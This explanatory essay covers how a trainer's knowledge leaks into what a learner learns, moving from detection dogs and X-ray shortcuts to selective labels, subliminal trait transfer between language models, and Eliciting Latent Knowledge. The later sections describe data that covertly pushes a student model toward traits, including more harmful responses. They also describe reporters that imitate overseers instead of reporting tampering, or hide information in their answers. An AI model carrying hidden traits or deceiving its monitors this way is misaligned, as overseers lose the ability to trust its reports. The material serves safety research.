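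DeChant and colleagues filmed a milder test with 20 professional and 39 sport teams. Each team searched three areas, and only the first two contained a target. The researchers told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. In the empty area, 40 per cent of the professional teams and 51 per cent of the sport teams gave a false alert, and the handlers' knowledge made no significant difference. Of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets and knew there were no more, two still called an alert.

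Knowledge changed how the sport teams searched. Teams whose handlers had not been told about the empty area searched it 69 seconds longer, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often. But the instructions did not measurably change what handlers said they expected to find, so this was not a strong test of the effect of their beliefs. In a second experiment, accuracy was similar whether the judge watched the search or faced a wall. The judge was a researcher who knew about unintentional cues, and a less careful judge might have given more of them.

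A dog that repeats its handler's hunch adds almost no evidence to it. Suppose an officer's suspicions about cars are right 30 per cent of the time, and the dog alerts in 90 per cent of searches when there are drugs. If it also alerts in 85 per cent of searches when there are none, an alert raises the probability of drugs only from 30 to 31 per cent:

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.595) ≈ 0.31

If teams gave false alerts in 15 per cent of drug-free searches, the probability would rise to 72 per cent. *Explosive detection canines in the field* tested 56 teams at three sites, and the highest false-alert rate in its realistic scenarios was 15 per cent, so the 85 per cent should not be taken as typical.

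A handler who only suspects where drugs are hidden can still cue the dog to that place, and the suspicion may be right. Courts have sometimes missed this. Ensminger and Papet describe an Iowa case in which the handler repeatedly tapped the car and said "Drugs!" The court reasoned that he could have cued the dog to the right place only if he had known that the drugs were there.

The usual safeguard is a double-blind test, but it can fail if the handler already knows where the targets are likely to be. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula*, a handler and dog searched for the winter shelters of adders in a double-blind trial. The handler knew the area from earlier surveys and unintentionally directed the dog to a correct site. The researchers counted only the dog's other find as independent.

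Trainers can also block cues while still rewarding the dog immediately. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, the handler turned away while a dog searched a row of boxes. An operator who did not know the correct answer watched by video and entered the dog's choice into a computer, which then showed a green or red light. The handler rewarded the dog if the light was green. The correct answer affected the reward but could not affect anyone's behaviour before the dog had chosen.

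Ensminger and Papet also recommend including searches with nothing to find, because these show whether a dog alerts just because people expect it to. *Evaluation of canine detection of COVID‐19 infected individuals under controlled settings* combined several of these precautions. Each run had nine positions with one positive specimen or none, in random order, and the handlers did not know which. All the specimens were new to the dogs.

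### How the examples were made

Hiding the trainer does not help if the trainer has left traces on the samples. In an Oregon case that Ensminger and Papet discuss, a defence expert suggested that the dog might be following the scent of whoever had hidden the drugs. A witness replied that the people who placed the drugs in the certification test wore gloves and walked to many parts of the area.

*Working Dogs* describes a less obvious trace, left when someone puts a dipstick into a urine sample. After the performance of some medical detection dogs fell sharply, Guest and colleagues investigated and found that this trace had helped the dogs in early training. A double-blind test alone would not have exposed this, because the trace is in the sample whether or not the handler knows the answer.

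The same thing happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists some of the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues found, including image borders, annotations and the markers radiographers use to distinguish left from right.

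DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers collected the images, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If the COVID-19 images come mostly from one source and the others mostly from another, any feature that distinguishes the sources will also predict the label. The person who assembled the collection knew which images were positive, and the match between source and label passes that knowledge to the network.

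Learning the shortcut lowers a network's loss. Suppose half of the training images show the disease, and the best estimate of its probability from the visible signs is either 90 or 10 per cent for each image. A rule that gives those estimates has an average log loss of 0.33. If a marker in the corner always matches the label, a rule that uses it can reduce the loss to zero. Adding images from the same two sources won't correct this, because the marker will match the label in those images too. In a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the disease, the rule will do no better than guessing.

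Testing at another hospital is useful, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it is not enough, because the shortcut may also work there. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, the patient's position could predict COVID-19 at both. The detector would pass the external test and still miss the disease in patients who can stand.

Removing obvious shortcuts may leave others. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reviews work by Bassi and Attux, who used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify them. Their heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but the experiments still showed bias from the image database. The source of an image may affect the brightness or contrast of the lungs themselves, which cropping cannot correct.

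The best safeguard is to treat positive and negative examples identically at every stage, with the same scanner, gloves and dipsticks. Developers can also check for leaks by blanking out the lungs in each image and training a network on what remains. If the network can still predict COVID-19 on new images from the same collection, the background contains clues to the label. The lung area could still contain shortcuts even if the network fails this test.

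### Which cases get a label

The trainer's knowledge can distort training even if every label is correct and every sample gets the same treatment, because that knowledge may determine which cases get labeled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing this "selective labels" problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients and researchers evaluate a diagnostic method on those patients alone.

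In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, all the scans look identical. A doctor feels each patient for a lump, which the scans do not show, and does not record the findings. The doctor orders a biopsy for every patient with a lump and for 5 per cent of the others.

| | Patients | Cancers | Biopsies | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lump | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| No lump | 800 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
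| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 240 | 101 |

A detector should report the true cancer rate for this scan, which is 12 per cent, but a network trained on the biopsied patients will learn a rate of 101/240, or 42 per cent. Let T be 1 if a case has a label. The network has learned P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 1) instead of P(Y = 1 | X = x). These probabilities would be equal if biopsies were unrelated to cancer among patients with the same scan, but the two are related through the doctor's private information.

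Collecting more cases in the same way does not fix the detector, and an ordinary test on held-back cases does not reveal the fault. About 42 per cent of the held-back biopsies will also find cancer, so the faulty detector will look well calibrated. A detector that gave the correct 12 per cent would appear to underestimate the risk badly.

The mammogram researchers counted patients without a biopsy as healthy. Doing the same here would give 101/1,000, or 10.1 per cent, which is closer to the truth but slightly too low because it counts 19 patients with cancer as healthy. The error would be much larger if doctors missed more cancers.

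The bias can also go the other way. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) discusses tools that predict whether defendants will fail to appear in court if a judge releases them before trial. The data include this outcome only for defendants whom judges released. If a judge detains people who seem risky for reasons that are not in their files, the released defendants will be safer than detained defendants whose files look the same. A tool that learns from the released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing those detained.

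If the doctor had recorded the lumps, researchers could correct the estimate. They would find a cancer rate of 50 per cent among biopsied patients with a lump and 2.5 per cent among those without one. Weighting these by the 200 and 800 patients in each group gives

(200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.025) / 1,000 = 12 per cent

This correction assumes that some patients in both groups had biopsies. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts never select the cases that seem easiest to rule out. If no patient without a lump had a biopsy, the cancer rate in that group would be unknown, even with a perfect record of lumps.

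Without a record of the lumps or a further assumption, the data give only a range for the cancer rate. Between 0 and 760 of the 760 patients without a biopsy could have cancer, so the true rate for this scan lies between 10.1 and 86.1 per cent. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports results of this kind for decision-makers who see more than the algorithm does. It obtains exact answers only by assuming that the recorded information explains which labels are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled.

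The most direct safeguard is to label a random sample of the cases the trainer would have skipped. Doctors can't order needless biopsies, but they could follow 400 randomly chosen patients without lumps for a few years. They would expect to find about 10 cancers, and could then estimate the cancer rate in that group to within about 1.5 percentage points and the overall rate to within about 1.2. This would be far more useful than thousands more biopsies of patients with lumps.

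### A code between teacher and learner

Selection misled the learner in the biopsy example because the learner did not know how the doctor had chosen the cases. A learner that knows how a helpful teacher chooses examples can learn a great deal from a few of them. Researchers in the mathematical theory of teaching study how few are enough, and they had to rule out cheating to get a sensible answer.

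Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the teacher has a threshold t in mind. Numbers from t upwards are positive and smaller numbers are negative. The threshold can be any whole number from 1 to 101, where 101 means that no input is positive. By the formula for a perfect fit, about 760 random examples are enough for an error rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A learner that can ask about any number can find t exactly with seven questions, by halving the remaining range each time.

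A teacher who knows that t is 37 needs only two examples, 36 labelled negative and 37 labelled positive. No other threshold fits both. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

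TD(C) = max over rules c in C of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

For thresholds it is 2. Only the extreme cases need fewer, since a positive 1 or a negative 100 is enough by itself.

The teacher and learner could do better by agreeing on a code beforehand. To teach a threshold t up to 100, the teacher shows the number 101 − t with its correct label. For a threshold of 37, the teacher shows 64, labelled positive, and the learner subtracts 64 from 101 to get 37. The learner ignores the label because the number alone gives the threshold. If inputs can have unlimited decimal places, the digits of a single example could encode any rule that the two can write down. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) calls this a "coding-trick" that could make teaching look arbitrarily easy.

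This is the smuggling objection in mathematical form, since the teacher hands over the answer while appearing only to give examples. In 1996 Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a restriction to prevent this. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains that a learner that has inferred a rule from the teacher's examples must keep that rule when it sees more examples consistent with it.

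The subtraction code breaks this rule. The teacher shows 64 for a threshold of 37 and 71 for a threshold of 30. Suppose the learner sees both numbers, labelled positive. If the teacher chose 64, then 71 is additional evidence that agrees with 37, so the learner must guess 37. By the same reasoning, the learner must guess 30 if the teacher chose 71. The examples are the same in both cases, so no learner can meet both requirements.

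Two rules clash if each one fits the examples the teacher would use for the other. A teaching method is non-clashing if no two rules clash under it. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) shows that, of all methods that meet Goldman and Mathias's condition, non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples in the worst case.

The teacher then needs only one example to teach a threshold. It shows t itself, labelled positive, and the learner guesses the lowest positive number it has seen. (If no number is positive, the teacher shows 100 labelled negative.) Further correctly labelled examples cannot change the guess, because every other positive number is higher. So the teacher can still communicate through its choice of example, despite the rule against collusion. If a learner saw 37 in a random sample, it would have little reason to think that the threshold was exactly 37.

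The VC dimension of thresholds is also 1. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* claims that non-clashing teaching never needs more examples than the VC dimension. This would connect the number of examples a learner needs with a good teacher to the number it needs without one. But *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), published seven months later, still presents the bound as a question, so it may be too early to rely on the proof.

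The teacher here leaks only a general rule, which the learner can apply without further help. A code is harmful if it reveals the answers to particular cases, for example if an assistant gave every cancer scan an even file number.

A developer can guard against codes by having someone who does not know the labels choose, order and name the cases for the final test. The developer can also retrain the detector on the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the retrained detector does much worse, the trainer's choice of examples conveyed information, and the final test will show whether that information was a usable rule.

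### Traits that pass through shared weights

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, for example. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
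2. The researchers discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining responses, without the teacher's system prompt.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats, although its training data mentioned no animals. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and less consistently in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

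### Why a shared starting point matters

A short theorem explains how this could happen if teacher and student start with the same weights, θ. Suppose a little training has moved the teacher's weights to θ + d. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives that says how the model's outputs change as its weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs under squared loss, its first small step is

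η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training inputs. To see whether this step goes in the same general direction as the teacher's change d, take the dot product of the two:

η Σ |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If d was a gradient step that reduced some loss, such as one that measures how rarely the model names owls, then to a first approximation the student's step will also reduce that loss or leave it unchanged. This holds even though the inputs are about numbers instead of owls.

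The argument requires both models to start from the same weights. Otherwise, the difference between their outputs would no longer be J(x)d, and the dot product could have either sign. A dog and its handler have no shared weights, nor do a mammography network and a pathologist. This kind of leak therefore mainly concerns models that learn from copies of themselves, as in on-policy self-distillation, or from closely related models.

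The theorem covers only a single small step and gives the direction of the effect, not its size. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the experiment with numbers the teacher only received an instruction.

Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give an account that covers instructions. It assumes that the log probability of a response r to a prompt p, under a system prompt s, is roughly a dot product of two vectors:

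log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

An instruction to love owls then shifts φ in some direction v. Lists of numbers the teacher writes under that instruction tend to be slightly more probable with the instruction than without it, so their vectors ψ point slightly along v. Fine-tuning adds up these small effects and moves the student along v, almost as if someone had given it the instruction.

Inspecting individual examples may not reveal the problem. Suppose each list of numbers pushes the student towards owls by 0.05 on average, with random variation of about 1 in either direction. An inspector could learn almost nothing from one list. But 10,000 lists would push the student by 500 in total, while the random variation would add up to only about 100.

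If that account is right, a trainer doesn't need a teacher model to write the data and can simply select from existing data. Syla and Li describe experiments with ordinary preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. The researchers gave each example the score

[log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

which measures how much the instruction s strengthens the model's preference for r⁺. They removed examples that were directly related to the target behaviour and trained a student on the highest-scoring ones that remained. The selected data could make students favour a particular animal, answer in another language although all the examples were in English, or give more harmful responses. As with the code for thresholds, the message was in the choice of examples.

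Syla and Li also report that the model scoring the examples can differ from the one learning from them, which limits how much protection a different base model provides. They attribute this to similarities in how models represent prompts and responses. Ordinary text may therefore carry a trait between unrelated models more easily than random numbers do, though that is a guess.

### How fragile the effect is

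Nief and colleagues found that transmission through numbers depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and high ranks. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Another open model, Llama 3.1, did not show the effect.

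The system prompt mattered just as much. The table shows how often Qwen's responses named wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Each row uses the rank with the strongest effect.

| System prompt in the student's training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with an empty system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You are Qwen…" (rank 32) | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
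| "You are ChatGPT…" (rank 8) | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

The trait appeared strongly only when the system prompt in testing matched the one in training. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", the trait almost vanished. The student had apparently learned to associate the teacher's preference with a name present throughout its training.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait. They are consistent with the theorem, which allows the effect to be negligible. A student with more freedom to change its weights may learn to imitate the numbers without changing its preferences. But it may be too strong to call the effect a LoRA artefact, because Cloud and colleagues found it most consistently through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose what method that service uses.

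The simplest precaution is to take labels from a person, a laboratory test or an unrelated model, and to give the student only the verdict. A yes or no leaves much less room for a hidden trait than a page of text. If the teacher must write text, developers can exclude from training the places where its predictions differ from the student's. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which this eliminated the effect. Developers should also test the student for unrelated traits under the same system prompt used in training. The student that named wolves 98 per cent of the time would have seemed almost normal with an empty prompt.

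## Learning to predict the trainer instead of the truth

Even if every label is correct and nothing about the trainer leaks into the examples, two rules can fit the labels, one that works out the true answer and one that predicts the trainer's answer. The rules agree whenever the trainer is right, so correct labels cannot distinguish them.

The difference matters most when the learner has information that the trainer lacks. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider AI systems that predict the world better than people do. Such a system may have worked out facts that nobody can see, which they call latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the system to report those facts.

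### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that controls a vault and protects a diamond from robbers. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot follow the system's more complicated plans. The system includes a predictor, which uses recent footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that would produce a predicted video they like.

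A video of a diamond on its pedestal may mean that the diamond is safe, or that the plan swaps in a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. To predict the false picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. Roughly, Christiano and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if some feature of its computation tracks the fact and that feature improves the model's predictions.

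One proposal is to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A probe is a very simple reporter. Here X is the question and the internal state, and Y is a person's answer. People label only the cases they are sure about, and the hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that would fool them.

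Two reporters fit those labels. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the room. The "human simulator" extracts only the predicted video and the actions from the predictor's internal state, then computes what a person would conclude from them.

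| Case | Is the diamond there? | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robber stopped | yes | diamond | yes | yes |
| Obvious theft | no | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Hidden theft | no | diamond | no | yes |

Training covers only the first two rows, so both reporters have zero loss. If people make mistakes, the simulator has an advantage. Suppose people label a million cases and get one in a thousand wrong, always because the video misled them. The simulator reproduces these mistakes. The translator cannot predict which labels will be wrong, so its log loss averages at least 0.0114 bits per case, or about 11,400 bits in total. A learning method that weighs fit against simplicity could therefore select the simulator even if it took 11,000 more bits to describe.

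Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they see promising ways to reduce them. For example, trainers could penalize an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and recheck the few labels that most affect the result. But the problem remains even when every label is correct.

### What a staged theft rules out

A trainer can get labels for hidden thefts by staging them. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. An operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9 to hide a theft. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it was stolen and labels the case "stolen".

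The operator's plan is the privileged information Z, and it gives the trainer information that more video would not. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training will penalize it. The translator gets it right if the predictor detected the tampering.

But the operator used a trick that people can understand. A reporter can use what people know about cameras to check for all 100 weaknesses and find number 9, the one the operator used. It can then give the operator's answer without learning to translate the predictor's knowledge. Later, the vault's AI system might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The predictor represents this, but the reporter finds no trick that people know about, so it answers that the diamond is safe.

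A secret second camera has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a trainer who labels cases using a camera whose footage the predictor never has to predict. If the predictor can infer that the camera exists, perhaps from the trainer's past behaviour, a reporter can compute what both cameras would show and what the trainer would conclude.

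The argument behind these examples runs as follows:

1. Training judges a reporter only by how well its answers match the trainer's labels.
2. The labels are true in every training case, and the predictor represents the facts that make them true.
3. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge therefore matches every label.
4. The predictor's internal state also contains enough to compute what this trainer would answer, so a reporter that imitates the trainer matches every label too.
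5. In some other cases, the predictor represents the truth and this trainer would be wrong.
6. So the labels fit two reporters that disagree about those cases, and something other than the labels determines which one training finds.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that training will find the imitator. It also depends heavily on the fourth premise. A trainer could try to make that premise false by staging thefts that are easy to read off from the predictor's state but very hard to infer from the video. The thefts could involve encrypted messages, whose contents the operator knows and an observer cannot decode, but the predictor probably cannot decode them either, so the translator would fail as well.

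Imitating the operator also has no clear meaning for a theft that nobody staged. The operator was right because he had planned the theft, but when an AI system devises the attack, no person has planned it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter might compute the answer of an operator who found the same actions by luck and was as surprised as any observer. A reporter could also give the answer of someone who had planned this attack, which would be true. Both reporters fit the training labels.

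### Does a better trainer end the problem?

The obvious response is to improve the trainer again. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help people do science much faster, and assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work well. An operator with such assistants could stage thefts that no unaided person would understand.

The difficulty is that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, may find useful knowledge with less computation than anything resembling science would need. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the original system. With so little extra computation, the trainer may never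 learn what the network knows.

| Who labels the cases | Imitator that still fits the labels | Where the imitator fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone watching the camera | computes what a viewer would believe | thefts the camera misses |
| The person who staged the theft | checks every trick people know | tricks beyond human knowledge |
| An operator with AI research assistants | uses the best model people could understand on the budget | tricks that only the predictor's model covers |

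Each improvement to the trainer should reduce the number of cases in which the predictor represents the truth but the trainer would be wrong. If no such cases remain, the imitator and the translator agree about everything the predictor represents, so it no longer matters which one training finds. If the trainer never catches up with the predictor, the failures move to harder cases.

Even a small W can be dangerous, because the system searches for plans that look good. Suppose 1 per cent of plans stop the robber and another 1 per cent fake the video. Then half of the plans that look good are fakes. If a better trainer catches 90 per cent of the fakes, only about 9 per cent of the plans that still look good are fakes. But if a more skilful robber reduces the share of plans that work to 0.1 per cent, half of the plans that look good are fakes again.

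The trainer could also ask another AI system for an experiment that would expose any tampering, but the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and produce convincing signs of a problem in an untouched vault. The trainer could treat only short experiments as evidence of real tampering, on the assumption that tampering takes fewer steps to expose than to create, but the Alignment Research Center describes how this test could fail. Suppose that tampering that took 10N + 100 steps can be exposed in N steps. Tampering that took 200 steps then needs only 10 to expose, but tampering that took 2,100 steps needs 200. In an untouched vault, an AI system could tamper lightly and reveal it in about 110 steps in total. The most thoroughly tampered vault would therefore look safer than the untouched one, because its experiment would be longer.

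### Teaching people what the network learned

Imitative generalization tries to give the trainer whatever gradient descent can learn. Instead of training a network to make predictions directly, developers search for a change z to people's own understanding that would let them make the predictions. In simplified form, the search maximizes

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

xᵢ is the early footage and the actions, and yᵢ is the later footage. P(z) is how plausible people find the change z, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give to the later footage after accepting z. Asking people about every possible change would take too long, so a network learns to imitate their predictions. People who have adopted the best z then operate the vault and label the results.

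If this works, the trainer knows roughly what the predictor would have known. Christiano and colleagues call the method speculative, but their main objection applies even if it works perfectly. The z that predicts the video best may not contain anything people would recognize as a diamond. It might describe only fundamental fields, or use patterns people have no words for. People could then follow its calculations and predict every pixel without being able to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

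They compare this to receiving the code of a simulated universe, along with a program that turns it into video. It might take people a few years to find themselves in the code, whereas discovering the laws behind it could have taken tens of thousands. The match might be obvious once people saw it, but they would still need a way to recognize the right match between the code and ordinary objects. Finding that match is the task the direct translator was supposed to perform.

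### Why the simulator might be easier to learn

If labels cannot favour the translator over the simulator, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. The translator seems simpler at first, because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's state. The simulator must also model how people connect those concepts and draw conclusions from a video.

Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons why the simulator might still be simpler than the translator. First, the simulator's size depends on people's understanding of the world, which doesn't grow with the predictor, while the translator may need more detail as the predictor grows. Second, a good predictor probably already models people, so a reporter might reuse that model to compute the answers people would give.

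They illustrate the effect of size with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To report such an object, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. A five-cell pattern is easy to store, but one that covers a million cells could take up to a million bits. The simulator needs only the rule that such objects move diagonally, and that rule need not get longer as the pattern grows.

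### Penalties on the reporter

Developers could try to tip the balance by changing what training minimizes to

answer loss + λR

where R measures some undesirable property of the reporter and λ sets how much it counts. This abandons the argument's first premise, because training no longer judges the reporter by its answers alone.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator if the predictor is small. If the predictor is large and works very differently from human thought, translation may need more parameters than imitating a person. With a separate reporter for each question, each one has to translate only a few concepts, but even one concept may need a very long translation.

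A penalty on computation time is more likely to work. The simulator must work through a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, reading them all may take longer than simulating a person. The penalty could still work if the training questions required people to solve hard problems that the predictor had already solved. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset of this kind and left it for further research.

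A third penalty depends on how much of the predictor's computation the reporter needs. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, and the screen later rips. The predictor can infer that the diamond is gone before it computes whether the screen will rip. The translator can answer at that point, but the simulator also needs the "downstream" variables that determine the rest of the video. Penalizing dependence on these variables should therefore favour the translator.

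The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft has not yet happened. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can determine either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter will answer "safe" when the robber has tampered with the camera and goes on to steal the diamond.

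Developers could also compare answers across many cases. Suppose reading one memory location repeatedly looks harmless to people but is a step towards corrupting the camera. When the system does this, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent, while people would put it at 1 per cent. Both put the chance that the system really protects the diamond at 1 per cent.

If the two events are independent, the translator reports both in about 0.5 per cent of cases. The simulator starts from the predicted video, which shows the diamond about half the time. People would explain such a video either by tampering or by a safe diamond, and would find the two equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 25 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 25 per cent, but both together in only about 0.25 per cent. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide in 6 per cent.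 (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent instead of 0.25, which is the share among videos that show the diamond.)

Trainers could penalize a reporter for such an odd pattern. A more elaborate imitator could then look for patterns that people would find suspicious and adjust its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably possible and may take less computation than translation, but they say their argument is far from watertight.

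### The reporter that uses a random seed

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes, announced in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, for strategies that survive all the known counterexamples at once. In one counterexample, the predictor may be so large that translation is slow, yet have a short description, as a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms. Another proposal, to favour reporters that work with only one particular predictor, fails in this case because an imitator can store the short description and give nonsense answers whenever the predictor does not match it.

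One popular suggestion is to use pairs of worlds that produce identical videos, with the diamond safe in one and gone in the other. Unlike the simulator, the translator gives different answers for the two worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains how an imitator could earn this reward without reporting anything true. The imitator would work out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then use the internal state as a random seed to choose one of them. Suppose the video leaves it equally likely that the back door is locked or unlocked. The imitator could answer "locked" if the digits of the internal state add up to an even number, and "unlocked" otherwise. Its answers would vary with the internal state, as the reward requires, but would give no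 information about whether the door is locked.

To prevent this, training could reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers might then be of little use. But the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. If it can choose its answers freely, twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, whatever the questions are about. Limiting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent would make this harder. However, a video usually leaves some details open, and the reporter could still hide information in its answers about them. If people think tampering is possible, whether it happened is one of those details.

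Another proposal is to test whether a second network can easily adapt the reporter to predict people's beliefs. If it can, the reporter probably contains a model of people. A reporter that imitates people could still pass if its model of them were stored in a scrambled form that is hard to adapt.

Sam Marks proposed requiring continuity, so that a small change in the predictor's state produces only a small change in the answer. Suppose a robber takes one second to put up a false screen, then half a second in the next attempt, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. The simulator reports theft in every attempt before that one, then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. The translator gives nearly the same answer each time. But a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world, just as adding "not" to a sentence reverses its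 meaning, and in such cases the translator's answers may jump more than the simulator's.

### Would gradient descent find these reporters?

All these counterexamples come from a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible world where it fails. A single coherent failure, however unlikely, defeats the strategy. The Alignment Research Center accepts that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". So the counterexamples show that nobody has a strategy that is guaranteed to work, not that training will usually produce a human simulator.

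One reason to expect the detector to learn the truth is that the predictor already represents the theft, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that reading off this representation is the most natural way to answer. Another is that a linear probe can't work through a person's reasoning by itself, so it can imitate people only if the predictor already represents something close to what they would believe. A network trained only on footage of an empty room may have no such representation, but a language model trained on human writing very likely does, so the concern applies more directly there.

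Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems may fail, with little warning, soon after AI systems surpass people. That is a good reason to look for a guarantee, but it does not show how likely the method is to fail with any particular model. Researchers can get some evidence by training models to give wrong answers in some contexts and testing whether a probe still finds the right ones.

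If Christiano and colleagues had to act without a solution, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering. When a reporter that imitates the trainer fails on a hidden theft, it will usually report that the diamond is safe, so even one warning deserves attention. This method works only if at least one reporter detects the theft and training doesn't reward any reporter for raising alarms.

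In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the Alignment Research Center found that most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered. No worst-case solution seems to have won general acceptance since, and LessWrong's undated reference page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls ELK an open problem.

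Studies of lie detectors from 2025 and 2026 have encountered practical forms of the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues describe missing labels, and von Klinski and colleagues found probes that tracked something other than the truth, although those probes were not simulating a trainer.

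## Detectors trained by experimenters who know the answer

Researchers who make a language model lie, make mistakes or hide a fact know the right label without having to detect anything. They can therefore test whether a detector learns to recognize the truth or only something that accompanies it. Most of these experiments follow the same plan:

1. Instruct or fine-tune a model to give false answers in some cases and true ones in others, and label the answers accordingly.
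2. Train a detector on the text of the answers or on the model's activations, without giving it the instruction.
3. Test the detector on false answers of another kind, such as answers to harder questions or lies with a different motive.

The third step matters most, because nobody will have ordered the lies that a detector meets in use.

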